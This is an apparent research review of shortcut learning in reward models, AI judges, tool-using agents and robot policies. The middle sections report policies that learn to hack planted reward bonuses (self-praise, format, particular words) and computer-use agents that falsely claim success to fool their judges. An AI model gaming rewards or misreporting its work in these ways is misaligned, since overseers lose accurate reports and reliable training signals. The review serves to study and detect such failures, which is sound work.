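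The increases are over-corrections, which the design of the new data makes likely. The feature appears only in the rejected answers of the new pairs, so it still predicts the outcome there, but with the sign reversed. The models learn to penalize lists instead of ignoring them. Moya and colleagues instead use ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature, with each answer labeled the winner half the time. The average loss on a tie is lowest when its margin is zero, so training on ties pushes a model towards indifference to the feature. This method requires knowing in advance which feature to vary.

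### Reward models that can see but mostly read

Some reward models score answers to questions about images. The image matters because a fluent, plausible answer can still describe something that isn't in it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained such models on three public preference datasets and then tested them without the images.

Accuracy fell by only 2.8 percentage points on average, and from 100% to 98.8% on one dataset, POVID. The text alone was almost enough to identify the preferred answer. POVID's rejected answers are standard answers with false details added, and Li and colleagues found that they often include descriptions irrelevant to the question. A model can learn to reject such descriptions without checking them against the image. A model trained on text alone remained highly accurate when preferred and rejected answers were equally long,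 so length was not the main cue.

The reward models ranked 91.4% of pairs correctly on new examples from their own dataset but only 68.1% on the other datasets. The one trained on POVID scored 47.8% on one of those other datasets, slightly worse than guessing. To test whether text cues were responsible, Li and colleagues trained a second model on the same comparisons without images. They then split the examples from the other datasets by whether this text-only model ranked them correctly. The reward model trained with images was on average 39.5 percentage points more accurate on the examples the text-only model got right than on those it got wrong.

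Some of that gap would appear even without a shortcut, because examples that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. But a model that used the image well should have been right more often when the text was misleading. Li and colleagues also gave more weight in training to the comparisons that the text-only model got wrong. This raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, which supports their explanation. They suggest that models rely on text because its patterns are easier to learn than those of an image. Hermann and colleagues similarly found that classifiers favour the more available feature.

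Developers of agents that operate computers often ask a vision-language model to judge from the record of a run whether the agent completed its task, and they use the verdict as a reward. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such judges on 1,019 runs from websites, phones and desktop computers. People had labeled each run as a success or a failure. Each judge received the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions at every step.

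The best judge was right 89.7% of the time. On a subset of 284 hard runs, its accuracy was 69.7% and the average judge's was 52%. In about two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted a task that the agent had not finished. Many of the hard failures end with the agent declaring success.

Sun and colleagues then changed one part of the input at a time:

| Change to the judge's input | Loss of accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
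|---|---|---|
| Different selection of screenshots | under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| No stated reasoning, actions kept | 1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No text from the agent at all | 7.2 points | 22.7% |

Rerunning a judge on the same input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6–9% of verdicts. The choice of screenshots therefore had no more effect than chance, while removing the text had a much larger effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely far more on the agent's own account than on the screen, and that this is why false claims of success fool them.

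The comparison is uneven, though, because one test removed all of the text while the others only changed which screenshots the judge saw and how many. The text also covers the whole run and contains facts that five screenshots may not show, such as what the agent typed into a form. Judges are often right to use it, as their lower accuracy without it confirms. A more decisive test would show judges the same failed run twice, once ending with the agent claiming success and once with it admitting failure, and count how many verdicts changed.

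### Is length always a spurious cue?

A complete answer often needs more words than an incomplete one, so even a perfect reward model that did not use length would tend to score longer answers higher. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that length bias is more than a spurious correlation, and that researchers should separate how desirable an answer is from how much information it contains.

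Some remedies risk removing a legitimate correlation between reward and length. Ye and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss for any correlation between the scores and a suspected shortcut feature. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, state their goal as statistical independence between the reward and irrelevant attributes such as length. Taken literally, both would treat it as a fault if thorough answers were longer and scored higher. Yang and colleagues also describe the goal as a reward that does not change when only length changes. This requirement is better because it allows a correlation as long as padding has no effect.

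The objection therefore weakens evidence from correlations but not evidence from edits. In the GSM8K test, both versions of the correct solution are meant to reach the same answer, so extra information poorly justifies DeBERTa's 34-point gain. Some length penalty from the newer models is reasonable, because a 477-word solution is arguably worse when 171 words would be enough. But the penalty should not be large enough to rank a wrong solution above a correct one.

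### Biases that were there before the comparisons

Developers usually build a reward model by training a pretrained language model further on comparisons, so some of its biases may come from the language model rather than the comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this on ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. They had each reward model score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about achievement and independence, like "freedom" and "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, like "love" and "friends".

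The developers of those models had used different data and methods, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, with identical comparisons and settings. The difference narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With a second dataset, mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. In an exploratory test with a third family, Qwen, that many comparisons did not eliminate the difference. The original Llama and Gemma language models showed the same difference before any reward training, so pretraining is the likely source.

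This is good evidence that comparisons are not the only source of bias, but it concerns value-laden words, not length or format. For length, Fein and colleagues' results suggest that later training matters a good deal, though five models are too few to settle the matter. The Skywork-Llama and AllenAI models both build on Llama 3.1 8B, yet the first lost 7.5 points when responses were padded and the second lost 25. The three Skywork models share a training recipe but have different bases, and they lost between 7.5 and 13.9 points.

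A bias inherited from pretraining does not meet the first of the four conditions for a shortcut if the cue did not predict the preferred answer in the comparisons. It may still cause the same wrong rankings as a shortcut, but a developer who inspects only the comparison data will not find it.

### From biased scores to worse answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that quality and style vary independently across answers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on a bell curve, and that the reward is

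reward = quality + 2 × style.

The variance of the reward is 1² + 2² = 5, so its standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer has an average reward of 3.95. For a given reward R, the expected quality is R/5 and the expected style is 2R/5, so the chosen answer is on average about 0.79 above average in quality and 1.58 above average in style. Without the style term in the reward, the gain in quality would be 1.77.

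Selection mostly improves style, but it also improves quality. With 64 answers, the gains grow to about 1.05 for quality and 2.10 for style. Quality falls only if answers with more of the favored style tend to be worse. If the correlation between style and quality were −0.6, the highest-scoring of 16 answers would on average be 0.22 lower in quality than an answer picked at random.

Actual length biases can be much weaker than this. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose among 64 solutions to each GSM8K problem. The mean absolute correlation between reward and length within a problem was 0.076. Their correction reduced it to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

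Reinforcement learning can do more damage than selection, because it changes which answers the policy produces. In practice it is hard to see when the damage starts, since nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. In rubric-based training, a language model scores each answer against a written list of criteria. They used that score as the clean reward and added 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature in the answer. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format.

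Wang and colleagues trained a policy with 4 billion parameters to follow instructions or answer health questions, with one feature per run. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. They date the start of hacking to the step at which both the gap between total and clean reward and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature pass a threshold. The last column of the table gives the trained policy's score on a benchmark for the kind of task it was trained on.

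| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio early in training | Start of hacking (step) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions: format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions: self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health: blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health: particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health: self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

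The policy scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark before training and 33.3 after training without a planted bias. On the health benchmark, it scored 42.8 before and 47.4 after. Two of the health runs resemble the best-of-16 example, where quality improves but by less than it could have. In the other four runs, training left the policy worse than before.

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Hacking generally started sooner when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature already common in good answers spreads along with them, while the clean reward discourages one that accompanies bad answers. Six runs is a small sample, and how often the policy produces a feature at the start probably matters too. Wang and colleagues conjecture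 that rarity explains the two runs without hacking, where the features were blessings in instruction tasks and the fixed format in health answers.

How fast the habit spread afterwards depended on how hard the feature was to produce. When asked directly, the untrained policy produced the fixed format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format run was the only one in which the habit grew slowly.

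Wang and colleagues chose the size of the bonus, so their experiment shows how a judge's bias affects training but not how large such biases are in practice. Their clean reward also comes from a language model, which may have biases of its own.

They then tested whether the start of hacking can be found without seeing the clean reward. They gave a language-model agent only the training logs, which contained prompts, answers, criteria and total scores, and let it run its own analyses. Its estimates differed from the reference steps by a total of 120 steps across the six runs. The format run accounted for 82 of these. In that run, the habit grew so gradually that its start ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold used.

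## Irrelevant cues in language-model agents and robot policies

The simulated users and game agents used small networks trained on a single task. Language-model agents and recent robot policies start from much larger networks that have already learned a great deal about text and images. This prior training could protect them from shortcuts, since a model that can read a question doesn't need a formatting tag to know what the question requires.

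### A tag that sets off a web search

*Spurious Tool Use* tests this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The model could search the web or run Python code while answering. Its training set contained 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 math questions, which usually benefit from code. In each run, the researchers added one tag to every question in only one group.

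They trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several attempts at each question (here eight) and makes the above-average ones more likely. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

The tags for the factual questions were a label resembling a web-index entry, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of them indicates whether a question needs a search. After training, the researchers gave the agent mathematics questions with and without the tag. The questions came from DeepMath, the source of the training questions, and GSM8K, the school problems also used to test reward models.

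| Tag used in training | Test questions | Searches, without → with tag | Accuracy, without → with tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 0.9% → 40.1% | 84.4% → 83.0% |
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 2.7% → 22.6% | 54.0% → 53.4% |
| "Reference" | GSM8K | 1.2% → 21.3% | 89.2% → 86.4% |
| "Reference" | DeepMath | 1.8% → 9.5% | 57.8% → 56.4% |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 0.0% → 9.5% | 93.4% → 81.6% |
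| Answer format | DeepMath | 1.7% → 23.4% | 57.4% → 48.8% |

The largest increase in searches was 39.2 percentage points on GSM8K, with the web-index label. On DeepMath, the largest was 21.7 points, with the answer format. Adding a tag at test time raised searches by at most 1.8 points in agents trained on the same questions without tags, so training with tags must have created the link between tags and searching. Even in the worst case, the agent didn't search on 60% of the tagged questions.

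### Why correct answers hide the habit

An agent's chance of answering correctly is a sum over the tools it might choose:

P(correct) = Σ P(choosing the tool) × P(correct after choosing it).

If the agent is right 84% of the time whether or not it searches first, it scores 84% whether it searches on 1% of questions or 40%. Neither the training reward nor the test accuracy changes with how often it searches. The web-index label comes close to this case, because the search rate on GSM8K rose by 39.2 points while accuracy fell by only 1.4 points.

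With the answer format, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 11.8 points while searches rose by 9.5 points, so needless searches can't account for the whole loss even if every one of them led to a wrong answer. The format instruction itself seems partly responsible. On DeepMath, it also reduced accuracy by 5.2 points in an agent trained without tags.

### When the tag took hold

The reverse arrangement produced no clear shortcut. The researchers added tags that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics questions and then tested the agent on factual ones. On questions from the training source, the notebook header lowered the use of Python by 0.3 points, and a tag reading "code" raised it by 0.7. Another tag, the line that opens a Python script, raised it by 5.2 points, but the same tag raised it by 4.1 in an agent trained without tags.

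*Spurious Tool Use* attributes the asymmetry to how well the agent had learned each task. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. The shortcut formed only for the tool that the agent had learned to use well. The paper suggests that agents may become more prone to shortcuts as they become more capable.

Two tools are limited evidence for this conclusion. "Competence" is also a questionable name for what differed, because before any training the model answered 58% of the DeepMath test questions correctly and only about 25% of the factual ones. Searching differed in that training improved the agent's performance on the questions that required a search. Perhaps a tag becomes linked to whatever behaviour training is strengthening at the time, however good the agent already is.

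The meaning of the tag also mattered. Putting the programming tags on the factual questions raised needless searches on mathematics by at most 3.5 points. Putting the search tags on the mathematics questions did not meaningfully increase the use of Python. A tag therefore had a large effect only when it suited the tool and the agent was learning to use that tool. It is somewhat unclear what "suited" means, though. The paper counts the answer format as a search tag because document-retrieval systems often use it, although the format doesn't mention searching.

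The researchers also varied how reliably the answer-format tag went with factual questions:

| Tagged training questions that were factual | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut largely vanishes at 70% and below. Fazla and Hashemi's inequality would predict some threshold, since a cue dominates when its strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the task feature. If the threshold is between 70% and 80%, the inequality implies that the tag is roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as strong as the content of the question. But their proof concerns idealised classifiers, and this experiment covers one tag with one training run at each level. The threshold could easily differ for another tag or a longer run.

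### A penalty for needless calls

The proposed remedy is to reward the choice of tool as well as the answer. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether each call was necessary, meaning that a competent model could not have answered without it. Each unnecessary call reduces the reward by 0.5 points. A correct answer with two unnecessary searches therefore scores 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with none.

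The penalty reduced searches on tagged mathematics questions to between 0% and 0.3%. With the web-index label, accuracy on the tagged GSM8K questions rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

This apparently complete cure is uncertain because the published results for the penalty cover only mathematics questions, where the right number of searches is close to zero. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would produce the same figures. This may have happened, because the mathematics questions in training never carried the tag, so the penalty could not act directly on tagged mathematics questions. Much of its effect may have come from factual questions that the judge thought answerable from memory. Measuring searches and accuracy on factual questions would show whether the agent still searches when it needs to.

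The study is small and synthetic. It uses one model, 30 training steps and a single seed per run, with tags that the researchers planted. It shows that reinforcement learning can quickly create this shortcut in a language-model agent, but it does not measure how often ordinary training data contain such a tag.

### Robot data that tie the camera to the task

In robotics, irrelevant cues can appear in training data without anyone planting them. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Many of these models learn from Open X-Embodiment, a set of over a million recorded robot episodes collected separately by different groups. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 27 of its sub-datasets. Most contain fewer than ten tasks, and their images vary far less than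 those in ordinary vision datasets. The sub-datasets also barely overlap, with only 165 of 182,158 task instructions appearing in more than one.

A policy can tell from the background or camera angle which training sub-dataset an image resembles, and so which few tasks are likely. In a simulated scene, Xing and colleagues instructed three policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three reached for a Coke can instead, which is a task from a different sub-dataset.

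To analyse the problem, they consider two equally large sub-datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks. Within each, viewpoint and task are independent. They measure the overall link by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the viewpoint reveals nothing about the task and 1 when each determines the other. It comes to

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two sub-datasets, in bits. With one viewpoint and one task in each, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, every variety is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link is 1/3.

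More variety weakens the link relative to everything else that varies, but doesn't remove it. In both examples, the viewpoint still reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from. Removing the link requires the same tasks to appear from the same viewpoints in both sub-datasets.

Their formula for this case is too optimistic. It implies that the link between viewpoint and task disappears once both sub-datasets contain all the same viewpoints and tasks, but the link can remain if the frequencies differ. Suppose that, of two equal-sized sub-datasets, the first uses the left camera in 90% of recordings and, independently, shows task 1 in 90%, while both figures are 10% in the second. Then 82% of all left-camera recordings show task 1, although only half of all recordings do.

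### More variety, and when it backfires

Xing and colleagues then manipulated these properties in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They paired each of two ranges of camera angles with a different set of object positions, then swapped the pairings for the test. People watched the recordings and scored each attempt 1 if the policy clearly did the task that went with the camera angle, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if this was unclear.

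They tested three policies, including π0, a vision-language-action model already trained on large robot datasets. Under some conditions, all three relied completely on the viewpoint. Widening the range of viewpoints within each set, or bringing the two ranges closer together, reduced this reliance and eventually led to some successes. The reliance fell before any successes appeared, so a policy can improve while its success rate is still zero.

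Adding viewpoints made performance worse when the viewpoint depended on the task. With each task getting its own viewpoint, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten reduced one policy's success on the swapped test to zero, because each new viewpoint had become another cue to the task. This is a stronger example of the problem in CoinRun, where varied levels didn't help because the coin never moved.

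They repeated the test on a real robot arm with two bags on the table. The left camera filmed only demonstrations of putting one bag on a plate, and the right camera filmed only demonstrations of putting the other bag there. After training on these recordings, π0 had a shortcut score of 0.6 and succeeded in 20% of attempts with the cameras swapped. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed by both cameras, reduced the shortcut score to 0 and raised success to 75%. Generating artificial views from the other camera instead gave a shortcut score of 0.15 and 55% success. Each condition had only ten trials, but the improvement from the third object is large, even though the new demonstrations didn't show either original task from the missing angle.

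Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) later replicated the main finding in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They trained a policy on two groups of tasks, each seen from a different side. When the sides were swapped, the policy never completed the instructed task, and its shortcut score was 0.73. They then trained the policy to predict a summary of the next few images that stays the same when the viewpoint or background changes. This reduced the shortcut score to 0.05 and raised success to 58%.

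The policies in these experiments learned by imitating the movements in recorded demonstrations, without any reward. Policies can therefore come to rely on irrelevant visual cues without reinforcement learning, though these results don't show whether reinforcement learning makes the problem worse.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't remove the reliance on irrelevant cues either. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning for further training of a robot policy. Reinforcement learning did better with unfamiliar instructions and with carrying out movements, but was only about as robust to visual changes. A plausible reason, given by Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *What to Ignore, What to React*, is that a reward for success doesn't specify which changes in the image should affect the action. Their method adds that information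 by comparing pairs of images. It discourages the policy from changing its actions when only the background or the distractors differ, and encourages it to change them when the target has moved. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised average success in unfamiliar visual conditions by 16.6 percentage points for one policy and 9.1 for another.

### Robots that succeed without instructions

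A policy can do well without reading its instruction if the scene reveals the task. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions from LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. In three suites the scene helps identify the task, but in the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, the scene is always the same and mainly the instruction varies.

| Policy | With instruction, all suites | Without instruction, all suites | Without instruction, LIBERO-Goal |
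|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.4% with instructions and 98.2% without them on the suite whose tasks differ in which object to pick up. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) had already reported almost no change on that suite. On LIBERO-Goal, two of the policies scored about 10% without instructions, which is what a skilled robot would score by picking one of the ten tasks at random.

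A policy that succeeds without an instruction needs only the image to complete the task, but it might still follow an instruction to do a different one. Fang and colleagues therefore also gave instructions for other feasible tasks in the same scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of attempts and the scene's original task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%.

Some of these failures may reflect missing skills, because the policies had little or no practice at the new tasks in those scenes. But removing the original task's object from one set of scenes raised average success at the requested tasks from 20% to 40%. This means the object had been distracting the policies from some tasks they could do.

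### Robots that reach for where the object used to be

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that picks up a bottle of salad dressing even when the instruction is a string of meaningless letters. If the bottle is missing, the arm still closes its gripper where the bottle would have been. These results suggest that the policy relies on the scene rather than the instruction, but doesn't depend on seeing the bottle itself.

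Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, used two changes to find out what determines where the arm goes. One swaps the requested object with another object and keeps the instruction. The other keeps the scene and requests a different object. Moving the object alone can't distinguish a policy that follows the scene from one that has memorised a place for each instruction, as the predictions show:

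| What the policy relies on | Requested object moved | Different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| The familiar scene | Goes to the old place | Goes to the original task's place |
| A place memorised for the instruction | Goes to the old place | Goes to where the requested object stood in training |
| The named object in the current image | Goes to the new place | Goes to the requested object |

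They recorded where the gripper first closed in five tasks. When the object was moved, five of the six policies still went almost exclusively to its old location. The sixth, π0.5, reached the object in 42 of 200 attempts but usually went to the old location too. When the instruction named a different object, OpenVLA-OFT and two other policies went to the location used in the original task, so they were following the scene. π0 and a variant of π0 went to where the requested object had stood in training, as π0.5 usually did, so in these three policies the instruction was overriding what the camera showed.

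Zhang and colleagues then blocked parts of π0.5's internal processing. The instruction can affect the movement by helping to find the named object in the image, or it can go directly to the part of the network that produces actions. On a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The ordinary test can't reveal this conflict because both routes lead to the same spot when the objects are in their usual places. In that test, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked.

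This matters for choosing a remedy. Fang and colleagues strengthen the effect of the instruction by computing an action with it and an action without it, then exaggerating the difference:

action = action without + ω × (action with − action without),

where ω above 1 gives the instruction more weight. Without further training, this raised π0.5's success at the newly requested tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%. But when Zhang and colleagues applied it to moved objects, successful reaches for a can of soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50. The arm mostly went for the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place. Their own method strengthens only the route through the image and suppresses the direct one. On moved objects, it raised π0.5's success from 16.6% to 40.8%.

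### How both findings can hold

In many robot datasets, each scene always appears with the same instruction and object position. *APT* (2026) shows why a policy can then neglect the instruction. Let H be the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. Reading the instruction can lower the best achievable training loss by at most H. If each scene has only one task, H is zero, so reading the instruction can't lower that loss. If ten tasks are equally likely in the same scene, H is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and ignoring the instruction can raise the best achievable loss by up to that amount.

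A policy can also rely mostly on the instruction instead of the image. If the soup always stands in the same place, the word "soup" is enough to send the arm there, and the image is needed only for small adjustments. A policy could then fit the data by recognising the scene, by memorising a place for each instruction, or by finding the named object. Because the data underspecify the policy, which rule it learns must depend on something else, such as its earlier training. Gerigk and colleagues find that the vision-language models underlying these policies differ substantially in how prone they are to visual shortcuts, and that their training method, task scrubbing, often eliminates these shortcuts.

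In Xie and Alanwar's *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), one policy architecture completed the instructed task in 97% of trials where only the instruction identified the task, but in 0% of trials where the layout identified a different task. A single policy trained on both kinds of scene scored 98% and 0%, so the same network can use language in one scene and ignore it in another. Xie and Alanwar caution that they observed this pattern in only three suites of simulated tasks.

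The results for π0.5 are harder to reconcile. Fang and colleagues found that it mostly did the scene's original task when the instruction changed, while Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly went to the requested object's old place. The two studies used different scenes and scoring. If the requested object had once stood where the original target now stands, a policy that followed the instruction to that old place would grasp the original target, and Fang and colleagues would count that as following the scene. In Xie and Alanwar's test, π0.5 obeyed the changed instruction in 28% of episodes and completed neither task in 42%, so it may well follow both the instruction and the scene to some extent.

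Xie and Alanwar also tried to plant a new cue by adding a visual tag that identified the task in every frame during further training, but the policy never learned to use it. The agent in *Spurious Tool Use* did learn to rely on text tags, although they were just as redundant, since a model can recognise a factual question without one. Timing may explain the difference, because the robot policy could already fit the data by using the instructions when the visual tag was added, while the language model was still learning when to search. Adding the same tag early in one training run and late in another would test this.

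## Tests that separate the cue from the task

In most of the convincing results so far, experimenters changed one thing in the input and watched what the model did. For example, they swapped two cubes, repainted a bedroom or padded a correct solution. Behavioural tests like these need no access to the model's internals, and the good ones follow a similar procedure.

The tester first defines the cue precisely enough for someone else to measure it, such as "number of tokens" or "luminance of the target" rather than "style". The tester then builds counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the cue. These pairs show whether the model responds to the cue, but not whether the cue can override the task. Testing for that requires a crossed test, in which following the cue gives a different answer from doing the task correctly.

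The tester should record what the model did as well as whether it was right, because behaviour can change when accuracy hardly does. For example, a tag made one language model search the web far more often with little change in its accuracy. Finally, the tester should repeat the test on several separately trained models, because models trained with different random seeds can learn different rules.

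### Four renderings of one scene

Selder and colleagues could not separate luminance from shape because their static distractor had the same shape as the target. A small change to their pointing task would separate the two. Suppose an agent learns to touch a sphere and ignore a cube. In training, the sphere always has a luminance of 0.4 and the cube 0.6, on a background of 0.9, and the arm has its own fixed luminance. Three rules would earn full reward: touch the object at 0.4, touch the darker object, or touch the sphere. The table shows which object each rule selects in four renderings.

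| Rendering | Sphere | Cube | Absolute value | Ordering | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.4 | 0.6 | Sphere | Sphere | Sphere |
| Both darker, order kept | 0.2 | 0.4 | Cube | Sphere | Sphere |
| Order reversed | 0.6 | 0.4 | Cube | Cube | Sphere |
| As in training, but the cube moves | 0.4 | 0.6 | Sphere | Sphere | Sphere |

Each rule has a different column, so the pattern of touches shows which rule the agent follows. The second and third renderings differ from the training scene by the same amount, and both objects are darker than the background in every rendering.

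The moving cube is a control because none of the three rules uses motion. An agent that fails there has trouble with unfamiliar scenes in general, so its failures in the other rows are weaker evidence about luminance. The control works only for agents that receive several frames at a time, since a moving cube looks like a still one in a single frame.

A second group of agents could train with a moving cube from the start. Luminance mattered much less to the simulated users in scenes with a moving distractor, so these agents might rely on motion instead. Reversing the luminance order would help test this, but an agent that touches whatever stands still and one that goes by shape would both pick the sphere. Another scene, in which the sphere moves and the cube stands still, would distinguish them.

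Twenty trials are enough to distinguish an agent that always touches the sphere from one that never does, but real agents may mix rules. If an agent touches the sphere half the time, estimating that rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 100 trials. Running more trials per agent doesn't reduce the differences between agents, which an average can hide. An average of 80% could come from five agents that each choose the sphere 80% of the time, or from four that always choose it and one that never does.

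### The same table for answer length

For a reward model, the cue can be answer length instead of luminance. Suppose the correct answer in each training comparison has about 300 tokens and the wrong one about 200. The last three columns show which answer gets the higher score if the model scores by absolute length (about 300 tokens is best), relative length (longer is better) or content.

| Comparison | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Absolute length | Ordering | Content |
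|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 300 | 200 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Both longer, order kept | 400 | 300 | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Order reversed | 200 | 300 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| As in training, with headings added to the wrong answer | 300 | 200 | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The usual reward model scores one answer at a time, so it cannot compare two lengths directly. If it has learned "longer is better", its score rises steadily with length, while under the absolute rule its score peaks near 300 tokens. A language model that takes both answers as input could compare their lengths directly.

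The last row differs slightly from the moving cube as a control. Headings probably appeared in the reward model's training data, and the model may already give higher scores to responses that use them, so a loss of accuracy in that row could reveal a second cue.

A tester can detect partial reliance on length by repeating the reversed comparison with gaps of 50, 100 and 200 tokens to find how much extra length outweighs a mistake. Testing in both directions also matters, because Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalise length. A model that simply favoured the shorter answer would pass the reversed comparison and fail all the others.

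### What a 40-point gap means

Suppose a tester runs 400 comparisons. The correct answer is the longer one in 200 of them and the shorter one in the other 200. The reward model gets 90% of the first group right and 50% of the second. The gap is 40 points, and its standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.041,

or about 4 points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 32 to 48 points, so the gap is not a fluke of sampling.

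The 50% may come from a mix of length and content judgments rather than from guessing. Suppose the model decides 40% of the comparisons by length and the rest by content, with 83% accuracy on the rest. It then scores about 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.9 when length favors the correct answer and 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.5 when length favors the wrong one. On this simple assumption, the gap between the two scores equals the share of comparisons the model decides by length.

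The first model averages 70% over all 400 comparisons. A second model that gets 70% right in both groups has the same average but no gap. On an ordinary test set, the first model would score higher than the second, because the correct answer tends to be longer. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. At 60%, the first model would score 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%, and the second would still score 70%.

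Both groups should use the same questions with the lengths swapped. Otherwise the comparisons in the second group may simply be harder.

### Easy, normal and hard pairs

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applies this design to about 1,300 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both answers, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled many attempts and kept one correct and one incorrect. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results.

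GPT-4o then rewrote the answers so that each has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed Markdown version. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the three hard ones. In chat, for example, a concise right answer averages 40 tokens, while a wrong answer with Markdown averages 489.

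The table gives some results from Liu, Yao and colleagues and from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models trained on 26 million curated comparisons.

| Reward model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 64.8 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 75.4 | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
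| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 74.4 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, experimental 40M version | 96.0 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The model in the first row had the best average in October 2024 but scored below chance on the hard pairs. SOLAR shows the reverse pattern, scoring higher when the wrong answer is the elaborate one. Among the top models, the newer Skywork ones have largely closed the gap. The models in the first row and the last two all build on Llama 3.1 8B, so the improvement must come from training rather than from a larger model.

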